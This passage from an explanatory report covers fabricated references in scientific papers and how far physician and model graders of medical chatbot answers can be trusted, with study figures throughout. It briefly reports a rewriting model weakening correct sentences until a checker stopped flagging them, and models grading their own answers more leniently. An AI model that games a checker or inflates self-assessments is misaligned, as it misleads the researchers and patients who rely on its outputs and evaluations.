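Authors' inexperience could partly explain the rise in hallucinated references. In PubMed Central, senior authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 27% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and in the other repositories the gap was over 60%. Less experienced authors may both use AI more and know the literature less well. But inexperience alone can't explain the rise, because there were inexperienced authors before 2022 too.

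Paper mills account for some cases. The *Lancet* group found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Mills can also use chatbots, so finding a mill doesn't rule out AI. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.018 points. That looks more like many authors accepting a few bad suggestions than the work of a few paper mills.

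The *Lancet* group also mentions changes in journal indexing. A change at PubMed Central could have affected the group's figures, but not those for arXiv, because Zhao and colleagues took the arXiv references from the authors' files.

Some nonexistent references are older than chatbots. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one that appeared in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a mistaken reference can look like a real publication to the next author who searches for it. If every fabrication in the *Lancet* figures for 2023 came from causes that predate chatbots, and those causes hadn't grown since, they would explain about 7% of the early 2026 rate (4 / 56.9). Language models very probably produced most of the rest, although neither audit can establish this for a particular reference.

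### The PNAS commentary

Some authors have explained what happened. The journal *PNAS* published "Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain", a commentary by researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel, on 29 September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 describe the retraction notice.

Editors at *PNAS* learned that the article contained citations nobody could verify. Most of its dozen or so references couldn't be found in public databases. The authors acknowledged that they had given Microsoft Copilot the PMIDs of their sources, had it turn them into formatted references, and didn't check the results before submitting. They also made the article's first figure with generative AI. The journal forbids this unless the software is itself the subject of the research, and it holds authors responsible for checking anything AI generates.

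A PMID is a serial number that doesn't indicate a paper's title or author, so a model that doesn't look it up has to guess both. A free reference manager would have correctly completed the seemingly clerical task given to Copilot.

Since the authors started from PMIDs, they presumably had real papers to cite and may well have read them, but Copilot's output hid those papers from the reader. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report on the *Lancet* audit argued that a fabricated citation proves the authors never read what they cite. This case complicates that argument, though the fabricated citations do prove that none of the authors read the final reference list carefully.

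Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) describes another case of the same mistake. A coauthor acknowledges at least 43 incorrect references in an article and blames a decision to rely on AI to format them. A survey that asked researchers only whether they used AI to find sources would miss these cases.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv do

Existing safeguards catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates of hallucinated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

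Some journals now check references by machine. 李 and 梅, citing the news site STAT, report that the *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no fabricated references in their published papers, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying citations. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if the suspect references are more than a small proportion of the total or seriously damage the manuscript's integrity. It also reports that PLOS was still exploring a system for all its journals.

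Editors disagree about how to handle published papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this would make other authors check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would first consider how the paper uses the reference. Topaz similarly prefers a correction when one or two fabrications are incidental to the findings.

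Bauchner and Rivara's rule would be easy to apply and would mean retracting all 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit. It would remove a sound clinical trial because of one false reference in its introduction, which seems likely to do patients more harm than good. However, judging each paper by the role of its references takes an editor's time, and publishers had dealt with fewer than 2% of the papers. A correction also shouldn't be enough if the authors can't explain how the reference got there, since the same tool may have written other parts of the paper. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution has to investigate.

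Besides correcting the record, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars whose names had appeared on hallucinated citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated citations tend to credit well-known people. When a name in a hallucinated arXiv citation matched a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real citations.

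Fabricated references have turned up at computer science conferences as well as in journals. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports a claim that papers accepted by NeurIPS contained more than 100 hallucinated citations. The Decoder reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 in submissions to another conference, ICLR. Reviewers at these conferences understand how language models fail better than most people do, which suggests that even experts need to look references up. The Agents4Science organisers used software to do this for every submission.

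arXiv has no peer review, but moderators screen what authors submit. In August 2025, references in rejected manuscripts were 4.5 times as likely to be hallucinated as those in accepted ones, although the moderators weren't systematically checking references. They were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. Because arXiv accepts far more than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still got through.

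Automatic checks should work well as long as the databases they rely on stay free of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found a growning number of works that are listed in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their own procedure accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so a fabricated title would pass once enough papers cited it.

Better models may lead to fewer new fabrications. The autumn 2026 models that rarely invent a reference in a general review came out after both audits had ended, and papers written with them are only beginning to appear, so the next audit could show a fall. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications already in print will remain even if models improve, and reviews that rely on those papers can repeat the error.

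### Real papers that don't support the claim

Both audits checked only whether a cited work exists, so they would miss a real trial cited for a result it didn't find. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than fabricated references and much harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. Researchers sorted the errors in two GPT-4 drafts from Indiana University by type, and only about one in five of the wrong references was to a paper that didn't exist.

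That proportion can't be applied directly to the published literature, because authors edit their drafts and may remove one kind of error more often than the other. If they mostly remove invented references, which are easier to find, a larger share of the remaining faulty references will be real but misused than in the drafts. A journal that installs an automatic title check would increase that share further.

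An audit of whether cited sources support the text would also need a baseline from before language models, because people miscited papers long before ChatGPT. The *Lancet* letter mentions earlier reviews that found some error in about one in four references in medical journals. Researchers could adapt Zhao and colleagues' subtraction by drawing random citations from papers published in 2021 and in 2026. Experts who don't know which year a citation came from would read each cited source, and researchers would compare the shares that fail to support the text. A few thousand citations would be enough to detect a moderate change, but a person would need at least several minutes to check each one, whereas software can look up a title in seconds.

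## How far expert graders and automatic checkers can be trusted

Checking whether cited papers support the text would require people or programs to judge each citation, and they wouldn't always agree. Nearly every error rate for medical answers also depends on judges who may disagree, and few studies measure how often their judges are right.

### How well physicians agree

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbot health conversations, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether a reply met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians were split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had just two graders, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts in that proportion would agree in 64.6% of cases. Kappa is therefore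 about

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most extreme graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain it. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Test writers could therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, although missing or ambiguous information accounts for only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

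Graders agree more on narrower questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers to 200 questions from German medical flashcards. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, even though they could all see the flashcard's answer. In *ClinHallu* (2026), two people with medical backgrounds labelled hallucinations in models' medical reasoning and reached kappas between 0.82 and 0.86. Those kappas are high, but with only two labellers the study can't show how much a wider group would disagree.

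### Small panels and graders who know the author

One lenient grader can noticeably shift the average in a panel of two, and a small sample adds more uncertainty. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared a model grader with five clinicians on ten hospital cases, using 30 clinician assessments. The model and the clinician agreed on factuality in 23 of them. Even if all 30 were independent, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

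Two graders "agreed" if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. That is easy to achieve if most scores fall in a narrow range. Two graders choosing at random between 6, 7, 8 and 9 would agree 88% of the time. A chance-corrected figure is more informative, and for clinical coherence it was 0.76.

Unblinded grading can bias scores in a way that measures of agreement cannot detect. If two urologists know which answers came from the newer chatbot and both expect it to be better, both may give those answers higher scores and still agree closely. An automatic checker's output can also sway clinicians, as may have happened in Fox and colleagues' test of AI scribes.

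*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a stronger design. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded answers to 159 items without seeing each other's verdicts or the model grader's. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The comparison shows how well a physician does on the same task, which is a fair standard for the model grader.

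### A checker for cardiology guidelines

Model graders that check facts usually compare each claim in an answer with a source, as SourceCheckup does. Researchers often count every claim the grader flags as an error in the answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) instead checked the flagged claims by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*.

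Researchers wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, without source text. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims, compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the checking and rewriting could repeat up to three times. The researchers tested four ways of retrieving passages, running each one three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 runs.

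The checker refuted 606 claims on the first pass.

| Finding of the hand check | Objections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Only the first row counts as true hallucination. Precision, the share of the checker's objections that were true hallucinations, ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four retrieval methods. Relying on this checker alone would have produced a count of hallucinations about twice as high as the hand check's. The same claim often came up in several runs. When each claim is counted once, 59 of the 160 claims the checker refuted (37%) were hallucinations.

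The checker also missed errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of those 59 hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. An internist reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful claims. After correcting for that, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 the checker caught.

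This weakens the study's main positive claim, that the system reduced hallucinated content about tenfold and left genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers. The 1.7% includes only claims the checker still refuted at the end. If the roughly 450 accepted errors also stayed in the answers, the total number of errors fell from about 735 to about 500, or by a third. This estimate is rough because it depends on five errors, and the interval for the reduction runs from a fifth to three-fifths.

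### Why checking was the weak point

When the checker wrongly refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 had to correct a sentence that was already right. Sometimes it weakened the sentence until the checker stopped flagging it, and sometimes it made the sentence false. Of the 75 distinct claims the checker wrongly refuted, 15 ended up wrong. Corrections also introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker was still flagging in final answers. A better writing model would have made fewer errors at the start, but the checker would still have wrongly refuted some of its correct claims.

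The checker's task was also harder than it looks, because it had to determine from five short passages whether the guideline covered the same kind of patient and whether "should be considered" contradicts "is recommended".

Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 refuted claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same passages. The two checkers agreed on 74.2% of the claims (kappa 0.505). GPT-5.4 upheld 234 of the 284 correct objections, but also 113 of the 235 that the hand check had rejected. Requiring both models to object would raise precision only to 61% and would miss 50 true hallucinations.

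The hand check may also have been wrong about some of those 113 objections. The internist reviewed claims provisionally classed as hallucinations but not those classed as checker errors, so the review could only lower the number of hallucinations. If all 113 were in fact hallucinations, overall precision would be 66%, and about a third of the objections would still not be true hallucinations. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger checker might do considerably better.

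### Model graders compared with physicians

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test that uses the same measure, defines macro F1 as the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". This prevents a grader from scoring well just by always giving the more common verdict. If physicians judge 77% of criteria met, a program that always answers "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

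Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as reliable as another physician, though that is a modest standard because the physicians' own kappa was about 0.36. HealthBench averages thousands of verdicts, which largely cancels out random mistakes but not biases.

Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them as correct more often than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. That bias could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. It isn't universal, since the fifth model graded its own answers more harshly, and graders from several companies agreed on the top models in the NOHARM study.

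The best automatic grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as the average physician agreed with the other nine (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). But physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, from about 3% of answers to the easiest questions to 14% for the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Most of the automatic graders were small models with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

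The choice of grader can also change the result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models given the same grading instructions agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (average kappa 0.118). In one category, they agreed on most answers only because all three nearly always graded "no".

### A judge that drifted

A grader can also change during a study. In the experiment on how requests for citations affect fabrication, Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge 31,980 citations that a database lookup had not confirmed. Partway through, the model's verdicts shifted towards "fabricated".

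| Citations, in the order judged | Judged without any lookup | "Fabricated" | "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of citations hardly changed, so the models being tested had probably not got worse. Less searching by the judge does not easily explain the change either, because its reported effort recovered in the last group but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern. About three-quarters of the increase in "fabricated" between the first and last groups matches a fall in "unverifiable", which suggests that the judge had become more likely to call a citation fake when it couldn't find the work, though Naboulsi could not establish why.

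The drift matters more for the fabrication rates than for the comparison between prompts. Naboulsi tested in several ways whether the judge's changes affected some prompts more than others. A comparison of the three periods found no significant difference. A test based on how much the judge looked up found one, but only because of the prompt that described admitting uncertainty as better than giving a wrong citation. The finding that asking for citations increases fabrication therefore probably holds, but rates based on the later verdicts are probably too high. Researchers could catch such drift early by including citations whose correct verdicts are known in every batch.

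The judge's first validation result was also less impressive than it looked. The judge agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on 96% of 50 citations, but 88% of those were real, so a program that called everything real would have scored 88%. On a second sample of 150 with more fabrications, the judge's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". When the judge called a citation fabricated, it was right 48 times out of 60.

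### False alarms in reference checking

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a large number of references. The *Lancet* audit checked 97.1 million references. If a system wrongly flagged one sound reference in 100,000, it would raise about 970 false alarms, nearly a quarter of the 4,046 fabrications the audit reported.

The audit appears to have done better than that. Its precision of 91% implies about 364 false alarms, or one for every 267,000 references.

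False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise in fabrications. At about 39 references per paper, a false-alarm rate of one in 267,000 references would produce about 1.5 false alarms per 10,000 papers. If that rate stayed constant, false alarms could account for over a third of the 4 fabrications per 10,000 papers found in 2023, but less than 3% of the 56.9 found in early 2026. The true increase would then be proportionally larger than the published one.

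Nobody could check 97 million references by hand, so software has to narrow the list first. At five minutes each, one person could check the 4,046 flagged references in about 340 hours, but that review can't reveal fabrications the software missed. Outsiders also need to know how the software narrowed the list. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the audit left out considerable detail about its methods.

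Journals face the same problem on a smaller scale. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on 2,526 entries, mostly from computer science, and *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) tested checkers on 3,356 citations from real papers. The last column applies the rates from these tests to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Correct and false alarms per 1,000 |
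|---|---|---|---|
| *HALLMARK* test: DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 4 and 42 |
| *HALLMARK* test: Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18 and 158 |
| *HALLMARK* test: DeepSeek-V3.2, no search | 91.1% | 70.2% | 18 and 688 |
| *CITEANCHOR* test: GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 14 and 461 |
| *CITEANCHOR* test: CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 16 and 18 |

The two tests used different citations, so only checkers in the same test can be compared directly. In this example, even CiteAnchor would raise more false flags than correct ones, though an editor could review 34 flags in an afternoon.

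Automatic checkers still make mistakes when they can search databases. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger let GPT-5.1 look references up, it caught 96.7% of the faulty ones, up from 83.7%, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the sound ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

CiteAnchor treats a missing record differently from a contradiction. For example, if a database lists no year, CiteAnchor doesn't count that against the year in the citation. The system first works out whether the citation is to a paper, a book or a web page, then searches suitable databases and compares each field. It uses a language model only for cases that fixed rules can't settle, then tries to identify the work the author meant. In one case, other checkers accepted an invented survey because web pages repeated its title, but CiteAnchor found that the survey's identifier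 led to a different paper.

Tong and colleagues call a citation "hallucinated" if the work is invented or if it is real but cited with serious errors. They traced 252 of 423 hallucinated citations to a real work, and in 185 of these only the author list was wrong. Many are therefore metadata errors, and a checker's score depends on whether the test counts these as hallucinations. CiteAnchor doesn't check whether a cited work supports the claim.

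### Firm and soft measurements

The most reliable measurement is whether a cited work exists, because finding the work settles the question. Doubt remains only about works that nobody can find. The three reviewers who checked 500 entries for the *Lancet* audit had a kappa of 0.71, which Topaz and colleagues misread as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so the actual rate of agreement is higher. If all 500 entries were flagged references and 91% were fabricated, a kappa of 0.71 means that two reviewers agreed about 95% of the time.

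Whether a source supports a claim is less certain, because two careful readers can disagree about how much a passage implies. But they can discuss the same sentence, and others can check their judgments if the claims and passages are published.

Whether advice is sound is the most subjective of the three measurements, because graders must weigh risks and guess what a patient has left unsaid. When the same blinded graders mark two chatbots on the same questions, the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than either score alone, because a strict panel will lower both. Adding graders makes the scores steadier, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Finding such a mistake would require tracking patients' outcomes.
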